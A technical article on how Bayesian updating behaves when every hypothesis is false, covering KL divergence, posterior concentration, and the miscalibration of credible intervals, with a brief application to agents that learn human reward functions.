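# Bayesian inference when the model is wrong, and what it means for agents that learn reward functions

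## Bayesian updating when every hypothesis is false

Bayesian inference is a method of learning from data in which a person or program assigns probabilities to rival explanations and revises them by a fixed rule as observations arrive. The rule comes from a theorem of Thomas Bayes, published after his death in the eighteenth century, and Pierre-Simon Laplace later applied it to problems across the sciences. The dominant school in the twentieth century was frequentist, which judges a statistical procedure by how it would perform over many repetitions. According to *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025), Bayesian methods came back towards the end of that century mainly because new algorithms made the calculations feasible.

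Much of the theory behind Bayesian updating assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, but few working statisticians believe this of their own hypotheses. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) write in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that they have never seen a statistical model that captured every systematic influence on its subject, and that in social science nothing has come close. So it matters how updating behaves when every hypothesis is false. This also matters for designers of artificial agents, because one proposal has an agent use Bayesian updating to infer what a person wants from what the person does.

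Statisticians use "model" in several senses. Here a *hypothesis* is one fully specified probability distribution for the data, and a *model* is the set of hypotheses to which the prior assigns some probability.

### Bayes' rule and one update

Take a coin and two hypotheses about it: that it lands heads 40% of the time, and that it lands heads 60% of the time. Before any toss, give each a probability of one half. These starting probabilities are the *prior*. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability that the observed data would have if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by its likelihood and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one:

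$$P(h_i \mid D) = \frac{P(h_i)\,P(D \mid h_i)}{\sum_j P(h_j)\,P(D \mid h_j)}$$

Here $D$ stands for the data and the sum runs over all hypotheses in the model. The left-hand side is the *posterior*.

Suppose that ten independent tosses give six heads. The likelihood of that sequence is $0.4^6 \times 0.6^4 \approx 0.00053$ under the 40% hypothesis and $0.6^6 \times 0.4^4 \approx 0.00119$ under the 60% hypothesis. Because the priors are equal, the posterior is 0.31 on 40% and 0.69 on 60%. Each head multiplies the odds on 60% by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the posterior depends only on the surplus of heads over tails, and two heads in two tosses would give the same result.

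People who disagree about the prior still compute the same likelihoods. Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, explains this by treating a likelihood as a degree of belief under a supposition. For a hypothesis about a coin, for example, the likelihood is how probable the data would be if the coin followed the hypothesis, whatever the real coin is like. A theory with adjustable parameters can also be compared with other hypotheses, because averaging its predictions over a prior on the parameters gives a single probability distribution for the data.

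### Log score and KL divergence

The *log score* is a penalty for a probability forecast. If a forecast $q$ gave probability $q(x)$ to the outcome $x$ that occurred, the penalty is

$$-\log q(x).$$

With natural logarithms, a forecast of 60% heads costs 0.51 when the coin lands heads and 0.92 when it lands tails. A forecast that gave probability zero to what happened costs infinitely much. (Some authors drop the minus sign and treat the score as a reward.) Over independent observations the penalties add up to minus the logarithm of the likelihood, which allows a second way of writing Bayes' rule:

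$$P(h_i \mid D) \propto P(h_i)\, e^{-\text{total log score of } h_i}.$$

Updating thus means keeping a running total of log scores. Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the log score is the only penalty that is both *proper* and *local*. Proper means that the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the true distribution, and local means that the penalty depends only on the probability given to what actually happened.

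The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, of a hypothesis $q$ from the true distribution $p$ is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

It is the average log-likelihood that $q$ loses against the truth per observation. It is never negative, and it equals zero only when $q$ and $p$ coincide. Splitting the logarithm in the expected log score shows how the two quantities relate:

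$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) \;=\; -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x) \;+\; D(p \,\|\, q).$$

The left-hand side is the penalty that $q$ can expect when the data come from $p$. The first term on the right is the penalty that the truth itself would incur, and $q$ does not appear in it. Whichever hypothesis has the lowest expected log score therefore also has the lowest KL divergence from the truth. For a fair coin the numbers are these:

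| Hypothesis (chance of heads) | Expected log score per toss | KL divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.7136 | 0.0204 |
| 0.42 | 0.7061 | 0.0130 |
| 0.50 | 0.6931 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.7136 | 0.0204 |
| 0.80 | 0.9163 | 0.2231 |

KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping its two arguments can change its value. If the true probability is 0.5 and the hypothesized probability is 0.8, the divergence is 0.223; if the two are swapped, it is 0.193. Bayesian updating involves the version that averages over the true distribution, since the data come from that distribution.

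### Models that leave out the truth

A model is *misspecified* when none of its hypotheses is the distribution that generates the data. Jewson, who gives this definition, takes no position on whether the model or the data is at fault. An outlier, for example, may be a faulty measurement or may come from a real process that the model omits.

The *KL-closest hypothesis* of a misspecified model, also called the pseudo-truth, is the member with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, call one wrong hypothesis "less wrong" than another when its divergence is smaller. If a coin is fair and the model contains only the heads probabilities 0.42 and 0.60, the KL-closest hypothesis is 0.42. If the model contains only 0.40 and 0.60, they tie.

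Adding hypotheses does not always fix the problem. Suppose the model includes every chance of heads between 0 and 1, but the "coin" is a device that strictly alternates between heads and tails. The KL-closest hypothesis is then 0.5, and its log loss stays at 0.69 per toss however long the sequence runs. A rule that predicted the opposite of the previous toss would be right every time after the first toss. The tosses are independent under every hypothesis in the model, so none of them can represent the alternation. Sprenger remarks that real coin tosses are often far from independent, and that people use the model anyway because it is an efficient way to study a coin's bias.

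In 1994 the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith named three views an analyst can take of a list of hypotheses, which Yao restates in *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019). On the *closed-world* or M-closed view, the process that generates the data is on the list, though nobody knows which member it is. On the *open-world* or M-open view, the process is not on the list, and nobody can write it down because they lack the time, expertise or computing power. The M-complete view lies between these: the analyst has a fuller account of the process in mind but works with a simpler list because it is easier to compute or explain. Yao sees little reason to think that any list contains the truth outside special settings such as computer simulations, where the analyst wrote the process. A Bayesian calculation has the same form under all three views, but how much people can learn from its output differs.

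### Bad priors, small samples and missing hypotheses

Misspecification is easy to confuse with two milder faults, because in all three cases the agent may favor a false hypothesis. A fair coin shows the difference. The model {0.4, 0.5, 0.6} is not misspecified for this coin, because it contains the true probability of heads, 0.5.

A bad prior might give 0.5 a probability of one in a million and split the rest between the other two. If heads and tails come out even, 0.5 overtakes the other two combined after about 680 tosses, and after 1,000 it has a posterior of 0.9986. No amount of data can correct a prior of exactly zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there. Assigning it zero in effect removes it from the model. Gelman and Shalizi write that for a Bayesian agent, the truth must be "always already partially believed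 before it can become known". *Cromwell's rule* avoids this problem by requiring a prior that leaves some probability in the neighbourhood of every member of the model. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) describes the rule as maximal open-mindedness.

With too little data, a sensible prior can still leave a false hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. Suppose a fair coin lands heads six times in ten, and the hypotheses that its chance of heads is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 start with equal priors. Their posteriors are then 0.20, 0.36 and 0.44. The updating is correct, and more tosses will fix the problem. After 1,000 tosses in total, split evenly between heads and tails, 0.5 has all but about three parts in a billion of the posterior probability.

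If 0.5 is removed from the list, further tosses can only move belief back and forth between 0.4 and 0.6, because Bayes' rule divides a total probability of one among the hypotheses it has. Jewson notes that in models with finitely many parameters, the influence of the prior fades as the sample grows, but more data generally do not reduce the effect of missing the true hypothesis. Typically the data only drive the posterior towards the hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence.

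The agent can't detect this from its own probabilities. Classical results going back to the mathematician Joseph Doob establish that, under regularity conditions and when the prior covers the truth, the posterior concentrates on the truth with prior probability one. Gelman and Shalizi point out that an agent whose prior leaves out the truth still thinks these results apply. It assigns probability zero to the data sets on which it would fail to converge, and those may be exactly the data it will see.

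### What a posterior of 0.99 means

Yang and Zhu analyzed tosses of a fair coin when the only hypotheses are that the probability of heads is 0.4 or 0.6. Both are equally wrong, and the data contain no information for or against either. Yet twelve more heads than tails is enough to push the posterior for 0.6 past 0.99, so 506 heads in 1,000 tosses, an ordinary result for a fair coin, gives that hypothesis a posterior of 0.992. The posterior ends up between 0.01 and 0.99 in only 27% of samples of 1,000 tosses, and in fewer than 1% of samples of a million. Nearly every large sample produces near-certainty in one of the hypotheses, and which one is a matter of chance.

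The probability assigned to a hypothesis cannot literally be the probability that it is true when the analyst knows that every hypothesis under consideration is false. Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, shows that the probability axioms then require each of them to have probability zero. Scientists still assign positive probabilities to such hypotheses. Linguists, for example, do so when they compare family trees that unrealistically assume languages split instantly and have no further contact.

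Sprenger objects to adding an extra hypothesis, "none of these", as a repair, because for a known idealization it would have to take all the probability, leaving no way to compare the others. Usually one also cannot compute a likelihood for it, since "none of these" does not specify how probable any particular outcome is. Gelman and Shalizi add that even where one could, it would not act as a small correction.

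Sprenger's own answer is to read every probability in the calculation as conditional on the model. A posterior of 0.99 is then the degree of belief one would have in the hypothesis, supposing that some member of the model describes the coin correctly. Someone who accepts that posterior need not bet on the hypothesis at 99 to 1 in the real world. Vassend offers an alternative reading, in which 0.99 is the probability that the hypothesis is the closest to the truth of those in the model, and argues that each reading can be translated into the other. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) interprets the probability only as the chance that a candidate is the most useful in the family at hand, and notes that sometimes none is particularly useful.

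Posterior probabilities from ordinary updating do not automatically measure how likely each hypothesis is to be the closest to the truth. Yang and Zhu changed the hypotheses about a fair coin's chance of heads from 0.40 and 0.60 to 0.42 and 0.60, which made 0.42 the less wrong of the two. After 1,000 tosses, 0.60 still received a posterior probability above 0.99 in 14.8% of samples. If the true chance of heads had been 0.42, this could have happened in at most one sample in 99, because the average likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis is exactly one when the model contains the truth. The posterior probability of 0.42 does approach one as the tosses accumulate, but for samples of between 36 and 11,611 tosses, 0.60 receives a probability above 0.99 in more than 1% of samples.

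Real analyses show the same instability. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) revisits a well-known comparison of nine versions of the Smets–Wouters model, the usual starting point for central banks' economic models. The original analysis gave one version a posterior probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 artificial data sets, made by resampling blocks of the original time series. Some version passed 0.99 in 35% of them, but the winners were spread over five different versions. They found similar behaviour in a brain-imaging study that had given a posterior probability of 1.00 to speech entering the network through one particular region. A fair number of resampled data sets favoured a different region just as strongly. Resampling only approximates what fresh data would show, but their analysis of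 linear regression also gives a reason to expect such swings. The log likelihood ratio between two candidates varies more from sample to sample when their best approximations are further apart, and how wrong each candidate is has no direct effect. The hypotheses 0.4 and 0.6 for a fair coin are a simple example, since they lie on opposite sides of the true value.

Which hypothesis is closest to the truth also depends on how closeness is measured. In Vassend's example, an analyst uses a straight line to approximate the relation between air pressure and maximum wind speed in tropical storms, knowing that the true relation is curved. An engineer whose building must survive the wind wants the line whose largest error is smallest, and background knowledge then rules out some of the steepest lines. Someone who judged a line only by its smallest error would prefer steep lines, since they are more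 likely to cross the true curve somewhere. Ordinary Bayesian updating uses KL divergence as its measure, whatever the analyst wants the answer for.

An agent can run the same calculation with reward functions as its hypotheses. A reward function assigns each outcome a number for how much a person wants it. Once the agent's designers add a rule for how wants turn into choices, each candidate reward function gives a probability to everything the person might do, so it has a likelihood like any other hypothesis. If no candidate combined with that rule matches how the person really chooses, a posterior of 0.99 on one candidate ranks it above the others but doesn't show that the person wants anything like what it describes.

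## Why the posterior settles on the closest hypothesis

When every hypothesis is false, the posterior usually puts nearly all its probability, given enough data, on the hypothesis closest to the true distribution in KL divergence. For a finite list of hypotheses, the proof takes a few lines, and the same calculation gives a rough idea of how much data is enough.

### The proof for a finite list

Take two hypotheses $h_1$ and $h_2$, and $n$ independent observations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from the true distribution $p$. Write Bayes' rule for each hypothesis and divide one by the other. The denominator is the same for both and cancels, and taking logarithms turns the remaining product into a sum:

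$$\log\frac{P(h_1\mid D)}{P(h_2\mid D)} = \log\frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{h_1(x_i)}{h_2(x_i)}.$$

The left-hand side is the log posterior odds. Each observation adds one term to the sum, and the term is positive when $h_1$ gave that observation the higher probability. The average of a term over the true distribution is

$$\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{h_1(x)}{h_2(x)} = D(p\,\|\,h_2) - D(p\,\|\,h_1),$$

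because $\log p(x)$ appears in both divergences and drops out. By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent terms approaches this value. The log odds therefore grow at about $n$ times the difference in KL divergence, and the prior contributes only a constant.

Now suppose the list has several hypotheses and one of them, $h^*$, is closer to the truth than all the others. The odds of each other hypothesis against $h^*$ shrink exponentially to zero. Since there are finitely many of these odds, their sum also shrinks to zero, so the posterior of $h^*$ approaches one. This holds even if $h^*$ is false. If the list contains a true hypothesis, that hypothesis is $h^*$, because its divergence is zero, the lowest possible value.

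For example, suppose a fair coin is tossed and the only hypotheses are that the chance of heads is 0.4 or 0.7, with equal priors. Their KL divergences from the truth are 0.0204 and 0.0872, a gap of 0.0668 per toss. A tail multiplies the odds on 0.4 by 2 and a head multiplies them by 4/7, so one of each multiplies them by 8/7. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds are $(8/7)^{50}$, or about 800 to 1, in favour of 0.4. After 1,000 tosses split evenly, they are about $10^{29}$ to 1. If the prior had favoured 0.7 by 1,000 to 1, offsetting it would take only about 103 tosses on average.

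The odds after 100 tosses vary widely around the typical figure. With 45 heads they are more than 400,000 to 1 in favor of the hypothesis 0.4, and with 55 heads they are only 1.5 to 1. The worse hypothesis, 0.7, is ahead in about 14% of samples of 100 tosses. But the expected log odds grow in proportion to $n$, while their standard deviation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt n$. For this pair, the expected log odds exceed one standard deviation after about 88 tosses, and at 1,000 tosses 0.7 is ahead in fewer than one sample in 2,000.

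The same calculation explains why, in Yang and Zhu's example, the posterior could favor 0.60 over the less wrong 0.42 for so long. Their divergences differ by only 0.0074 per toss, so it takes about 2,400 tosses for the expected log odds to exceed one standard deviation. The posterior settles faster the more the best hypothesis improves on the others, and it may take a very large sample to settle when all the hypotheses in the model are about equally wrong.

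### When two hypotheses are equally close

If the gap is zero, as it was for Yang and Zhu's hypotheses 0.4 and 0.6, the log odds have no trend. The same is true of the hypotheses 0.25 and 0.75, which both have a divergence of 0.144 from a fair coin. Each head moves the log odds by $\ln 3\approx 1.10$ towards 0.75 and each tail moves them back by the same amount, so the log odds follow a random walk. After 100 tosses, the surplus of heads over tails has a standard deviation of 10, and a surplus of only 6 gives odds of 729 to 1. In 62% of samples of 100 tosses, one hypothesis has a posterior above 0.99, and it is equally likely to be either of the two.

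The favored hypothesis can also change. Suppose the first 100 tosses give eight more heads than tails, so that 0.75 has a posterior of 0.9998. There is about a 79% chance that the numbers of heads and tails will be equal at some point in the next 900 tosses, which would return the posterior to one half. An agent that considered only these two hypotheses would put the probability of this ever happening at about 0.0003, because a surplus of eight heads would almost never disappear if the true chance of heads were 0.75.

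Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, give a similar example. The data come from a normal distribution with mean 0, but the model contains only normal distributions of the same variance with means of at least 1 or at most −1, so the means −1 and 1 tie for closest to the true distribution. Under conditions like those described below, the posterior then concentrates near the set of tied hypotheses but is not guaranteed to settle on one of them. They consider such ties somewhat artificial and know of no more interesting examples in the large models they study.

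Hypotheses can also tie because they differ only about outcomes that never occur. If two hypotheses give the same probability to everything that can actually happen, each observation adds zero to the log odds, so the odds stay at their prior value however much data arrives.

### Models with infinitely many hypotheses

Most statistical models contain infinitely many hypotheses, such as one for every chance of heads between 0 and 1. The proof for a finite list then fails at the step that sums over the other hypotheses. Each bad hypothesis still fits worse than $h^*$ in the long run, but at any sample size some bad hypotheses will fit the sample well by luck. For any sample, a very flexible model contains a hypothesis that puts nearly all its probability on the points that occurred.

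R. H. Berk studied this problem for models with finitely many parameters in a 1966 paper, *Limiting behavior of posterior distributions when the model is incorrect*. The basic result for such models is that the posterior concentrates near a KL-closest hypothesis. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a theorem that also covers models no finite list of parameters can describe, such as all mixtures of bell curves with centres in a given interval. The theorem applies to independent observations from one distribution $p$ and has two main conditions. Both use a radius $\varepsilon_n$ that shrinks to zero as the sample grows, but slowly enough that $n\varepsilon_n^2$ goes to infinity.

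The *prior-mass condition* is that the prior gives enough probability to hypotheses that are nearly as good as $h^*$:

$$P\!\left(h:\; E_p\!\left[\log\tfrac{h^*}{h}\right]\le\varepsilon_n^2,\;\; E_p\!\left[\left(\log\tfrac{h^*}{h}\right)^{2}\right]\le\varepsilon_n^2\right)\;\ge\; e^{-Ln\varepsilon_n^2}.$$

Here $E_p$ is an average over the true distribution and $L$ is a constant. The first inequality inside the brackets keeps the KL divergence of $h$ within $\varepsilon_n^2$ of the minimum, and the second limits how much the log-likelihood ratio varies from one observation to the next.

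The *entropy condition* limits the complexity of the model. For every radius $\varepsilon$ above $\varepsilon_n$, take the hypotheses whose distance from $h^*$ lies between $\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$. At most $e^{n\varepsilon_n^2}$ sets must be enough to cover them. Each set has to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, and every member $h$ has to satisfy

$$-\log E_p\!\left[\left(\frac{h}{h^*}\right)^{\alpha}\right]\ge\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\quad\text{for some }\alpha\text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

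With 10,000 observations and a radius of 0.03, $n\varepsilon_n^2$ is 9, so the analyst may use up to about 8,100 sets at each distance. If $L$ is 1, the prior must give the neighbourhood of $h^*$ a probability of at least about 1/8,100. When both conditions hold, the total posterior probability of hypotheses further than $M\varepsilon_n$ from $h^*$ goes to zero as $n$ grows, for any large enough constant $M$.

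To see what each condition does in the proof, write the posterior probability of the faraway hypotheses $F$ as a ratio:

$$P(F\mid D)=\frac{\int_F\prod_{i}\frac{h(x_i)}{h^*(x_i)}\,dP(h)}{\int\prod_{i}\frac{h(x_i)}{h^*(x_i)}\,dP(h)}.$$

The prior-mass condition keeps the denominator from becoming too small. A hypothesis in the neighbourhood of $h^*$ loses at most $\varepsilon_n^2$ of log-likelihood per observation on average, relative to $h^*$, so its likelihood ratio after $n$ observations is usually not much below $e^{-n\varepsilon_n^2}$. Because the prior gives the neighbourhood at least a minimum probability, the denominator has a lower bound of the same exponential order.

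The entropy condition keeps the numerator small. For each convex set at distance $\varepsilon$ there is a statistical test, a rule that flags some samples. The probability that it flags a sample from the true distribution is at most $e^{-n\varepsilon^2/4}$. On the samples it doesn't flag, the expected likelihood ratio of each member of the set has the same bound. Combining the tests multiplies the first bound by the number of sets, which is at most $e^{n\varepsilon_n^2}$. At distance $4\varepsilon_n$ the product is about $e^{-3n\varepsilon_n^2}$, and it is smaller at larger distances. For a large enough $M$, the numerator shrinks faster than the lower bound on the denominator.

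### Why a false model makes the conditions harder to meet

When the model contains the truth, $h^*$ equals $p$, and the average of $h/p$ over the true distribution is at most one. The average of $\sqrt{h/p}$ is strictly below one for every false $h$. A proof can therefore use $\alpha=1/2$ throughout and measure closeness by the Hellinger distance, which is based on the square roots of the probabilities.

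Neither fact holds in the coin example above, where the truth is 0.5, $h^*$ is 0.4 and the rival is 0.7. The likelihood ratio of the rival against $h^*$ is 1.75 for a head and 0.5 for a tail, so its average is 1.125. Over 100 tosses the average ratio grows to about 130,000, although the typical ratio is 1/794, because a few samples with many heads dominate the average. With $\alpha=1/2$ the average for one toss is still above one, at 1.015. Only smaller powers bring it below one, and its minimum is 0.994, at an $\alpha$ of about 0.17. To first order in $\alpha$, the average is one minus $\alpha$ times the gap between the two hypotheses' KL divergences from the truth. A small enough power therefore brings the average below one for any single rival that is further from the truth than $h^*$. The theorem requires this to hold across whole sets of hypotheses at once, which is a stronger condition.

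The mixtures cause another problem because they may lie outside the model and be closer to the truth than $h^*$ is. An even mixture of the hypotheses 0.4 and 0.7 gives heads a probability of 0.55 on one toss. Its divergence from a fair coin is 0.005, a quarter of the divergence for the hypothesis 0.4. No covering set can include such a mixture, so the analyst has to use smaller sets, and more of them.

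Some of the difficulty disappears when the model is convex. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that the KL-closest hypothesis is then unique, if one exists, and that the average of $h/h^*$ is at most one for every $h$ in the model. Suppose the model contains every chance of heads up to 0.4 and the coin is fair. The average ratio of 0.3 against 0.4 is then 0.96. Models with a few parameters are seldom convex. For example, an even mixture of two bell curves with different means is not a bell curve. Sriram and Ramamoorthi (2014), in *Posterior consistency in misspecified models for i.n.i.d response*, instead assume that expected likelihood ratios change continuously with the parameter. If the set of parameter values is also compact, such as a closed interval, the posterior concentrates without a separate entropy condition.

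For well-behaved models with finitely many parameters, Kleijn and van der Vaart recover the familiar result that the posterior's distance from $h^*$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The rate can differ when $h^*$ lies at the edge of the model. Suppose the data are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, but the model allows only means of 1 or more. The posterior then settles on a mean of 1 at the faster rate $1/n$. The rate is faster because the divergence just above 1 rises in proportion to the distance from 1, whereas around a minimum in the interior it rises with the square of the distance. After 100 observations the posterior has a width of about 0.01, compared with about 0.1 in the ordinary case, but it is concentrated near a mean that is wrong by 1.

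### Being nearly as good as the closest hypothesis without resembling it

In *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) aim to make these results more accessible, and their proofs do not use tests. In the central step, they consider a convex set $A$ of hypotheses that are all worse than $h^*$ by at least some fixed amount of KL divergence. They show that a single power $\alpha$ keeps the average of $(h/h^*)^\alpha$ below some $e^{-\delta}$ for every $h$ in $A$. Someone who believed that the truth was in $A$ would, after a few observations, forecast the next one with a mixture of members of $A$, which is itself in $A$ because $A$ is convex. Each observation therefore multiplies the expected $\alpha$-th power of the likelihood ratio between these forecasts and $h^*$ by at most $e^{-\delta}$, and $n$ observations multiply it by at most $e^{-n\delta}$.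 If the prior also gives positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of $h^*$, the posterior probability of $A$ goes to zero.

That leaves the hypotheses at some distance from $h^*$. These seldom form a convex set, so one has to cover them with convex sets of this kind, and prior mass near $h^*$ in KL divergence does not ensure that this is possible. Ramamoorthi and colleagues show why with an example in which the data come from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and $h^*$ is the uniform distribution between 0 and 2. The prior is spread over a sequence of rivals $h_1,h_2,\dots$, with no mass on $h^*$ itself. Rival $h_k$ has constant density $b_k$ between 0 and 1 and spreads the rest of its probability evenly between 1 and 1.5. The value of $b_k$ is a little below 1/2 and rises towards 1/2 along the sequence.

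The divergence of $h^*$ is $\ln 2$, and the rivals' divergences decrease towards $\ln 2$, so every KL neighbourhood of $h^*$ has positive prior probability. But no rival resembles $h^*$, because the uniform distribution $h^*$ gives a probability of 1/4 to values between 1.5 and 2, and every rival gives them zero. The posterior moves along the sequence of rivals forever without approaching $h^*$ in shape.

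This cannot happen when the model contains the truth, because a hypothesis with a KL divergence near zero must resemble the true distribution. When the smallest divergence is above zero, two hypotheses can have nearly equal divergences and still disagree widely. In the example they disagree only about values above 1, which are never observed. Ramamoorthi and colleagues therefore prefer a distance that weights each disagreement by the ratio of the true density to that of $h^*$. By that measure the rival hypotheses do approach $h^*$, since disagreement above 1 has weight zero. Whether the posterior "settles on the closest hypothesis" can thus depend on whether one cares about outcomes that never appear in the data. In a second example, they construct a prior that also puts mass on hypotheses close to $h^*$ in shape, and the posterior still fails to concentrate.

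### Learning the right function from the wrong errors

A false model can still give the right answer to the question the analyst cares about. Suppose an outcome $Y$, such as crop yield, equals an unknown function $f_0$ of an input $X$, such as the amount of fertilizer, plus a random error. The analyst puts a prior on functions and assumes that the errors are normal with variance 1. In fact, each error is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Every hypothesis in the model is then false, whichever function it contains.

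Under the assumed errors, the log-likelihood of a function $f$ is a constant minus half the squared difference between $Y$ and $f(X)$. If the true errors have mean zero and are independent of $X$, averaging over the true distribution gives

$$D(p\,\|\,h_f)-D(p\,\|\,h_{f_0})=\tfrac12\,E_p\!\left[(f(X)-f_0(X))^2\right].$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the shape of the true errors. It is smallest when $f=f_0$, so the KL-closest hypothesis contains the true function if the model allows it. A function that is too high by 0.5 everywhere has a divergence 0.125 above the minimum, and after 100 observations the odds against it are typically about 270,000 to 1.

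Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that the posterior concentrates on $f_0$ in this setting under their prior-mass and entropy conditions, assuming bounded functions and thin-tailed errors. If the errors have a nonzero mean, the posterior settles on $f_0$ shifted by that mean. If the model leaves out $f_0$ but is convex and closed, the posterior settles on the function in the model with the smallest average squared difference from $f_0$. In all these cases, the fitted distribution of the outcomes is still wrong. For example, when the errors are +1 or −1, the fitted density is highest at $f_0(X)$, where no observation ever falls. The width of the posterior can also be wrong, even when it concentrates on the right function.

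The assumed error distribution, even when wrong, determines which feature of the data the posterior finds. If the analyst assumes Laplace errors, which have a sharp peak and heavier tails than normal errors, the log-likelihood penalizes absolute rather than squared differences. The posterior then settles on the median of $Y$ for each value of $X$, and Kleijn and van der Vaart no longer need the true errors to have thin tails. In classical statistics, too, the median is less sensitive to extreme observations than the mean.

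An asymmetric version of the Laplace distribution works for other quantiles. To estimate the 90th percentile of waiting times, for example, an analyst can use a likelihood with a penalty of 0.9 for each minute by which an observation exceeds the estimate and 0.1 for each minute by which it falls short. The analyst need not believe that waiting times follow this distribution. For a single quantile, Sriram and Ramamoorthi prove that the posterior concentrates on the true value if the true density is continuous and positive there, the mean is finite, and the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of that value. They extend the result to quantiles that vary with an input, provided every region of possible inputs keeps receiving a positive share of the observations. If every observation had the same input, the data could not show how the quantile changes with it.

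## Credible intervals and model checks when the model is wrong

When a posterior settles on one value, its width is supposed to indicate how precisely the data have located that value. Statisticians usually report this precision as a *credible interval*, a range to which the posterior gives a chosen probability, such as 95%. One way to judge the interval is by its *coverage*, the fraction of intervals that would contain the value being estimated if many people each drew a fresh sample and computed an interval from it. In a smooth model that contains the truth, the coverage of a 95% interval approaches 95% as the sample grows, but in a misspecified model it can be almost anything.

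### The shape of the posterior in large samples

The *Bernstein–von Mises theorem* describes the posterior in large samples for smooth models with finitely many parameters. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, extended it to models that leave out the truth. Let $\theta^*$ be the KL-closest parameter value and $\hat\theta$ the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that fits the sample best. After $n$ independent observations the posterior is approximately

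$$\text{Normal}\!\left(\hat\theta,\ \frac{1}{nV}\right),$$

where $V$ is the second derivative of the KL divergence $D(p\,\|\,h_\theta)$ at $\theta^*$. The centre $\hat\theta$ approaches $\theta^*$ as the sample grows. The curvature $V$ measures how quickly the average fit worsens as $\theta$ moves away from $\theta^*$. It appears in the variance because, near its peak, the log-likelihood is roughly a constant minus $\tfrac{n}{2}V(\theta-\hat\theta)^2$, and the exponential of that expression is a bell curve with variance $1/(nV)$. The prior hardly changes over so narrow a range and drops out.

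How far $\hat\theta$ really strays from $\theta^*$ between samples is a separate matter. Let $s(x)$ be the slope of $\log h_\theta(x)$ at $\theta^*$, known as the *score*. It averages zero over the true distribution, because $\theta^*$ minimizes the divergence. The estimate is approximately

$$\hat\theta \approx \theta^* + \frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i),$$

so its variance is $K/(nV^2)$, where $K$ is the average of $s(x)^2$ over the true distribution. With several parameters, $V$ and $K$ are matrices and the variance becomes $V^{-1}KV^{-1}/n$. Statisticians call this the *sandwich covariance*, because $K$ sits between two copies of $V^{-1}$.

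When the model contains the truth, $K$ equals $V$ and the two variances agree. Otherwise the variances generally differ, and the posterior variance leaves out $K$, which measures how strongly the real observations shift the estimate. Kleijn and van der Vaart also show that the posterior mean and median vary from sample to sample with the sandwich covariance, however narrow the posterior is.

The theorem requires a single KL-closest value in the interior of the model and a prior density that is continuous and positive around it, so it does not apply to the ties described earlier or to the example where the closest mean lay at the edge of the allowed range. It also requires the posterior to rule out distant parameter values, which the compactness and continuity conditions of the previous section guarantee.

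### A 95% interval that covers 49% of the time

Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate the mismatch with a normal model whose mean is unknown and whose standard deviation is fixed at 1. Suppose the data really have mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The KL-closest mean is 0, which is correct. The curvature $V$ is 1, the score is the observation, and $K$ is 9.

With 100 observations, the 95% credible interval extends 0.196 on either side of the sample mean. The sample mean has a standard deviation of 0.3, so an interval with 95% coverage would have to extend 0.588. The credible interval contains the true mean, 0, only when the sample mean is within 0.196 of it, or 0.65 standard deviations, which happens in about 49% of samples. With 10,000 observations, the interval and the standard deviation of the sample mean are both ten times smaller, so the coverage is still 49%.

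| True standard deviation of the data | Coverage of the 95% credible interval |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 30 | 5% |

In this case the analyst can easily fix the problem by treating the standard deviation as a second unknown. Its posterior then concentrates around 3, and the interval for the mean widens to the right size. This works even if the data are not normal, provided that their variance is finite.

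A larger model does not help if it keeps the wrong assumption. If a clerical error enters every observation nine times and the model treats the copies as independent, the interval is again three times too narrow. Coverage is again 49%, even when the model treats the standard deviation as unknown. For the alternating "coin" of the first section, the interval is too wide. Every 1,000 tosses contain exactly 500 heads, yet the 95% interval for the chance of heads runs from about 0.47 to 0.53. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) extends the theory to models with a separate hidden quantity for each group or individual, where credible sets can also be too narrow or too wide depending on the true distribution.

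A learning rate of 1/9 would restore the coverage in the example with standard deviation 3. With several parameters, a single rate can do this only when $K$ is proportional to $V$. Tamano and Tomo (2025, *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*) therefore rescale posterior draws so that their covariance matches an estimate of the sandwich covariance.

### The right width around the wrong value

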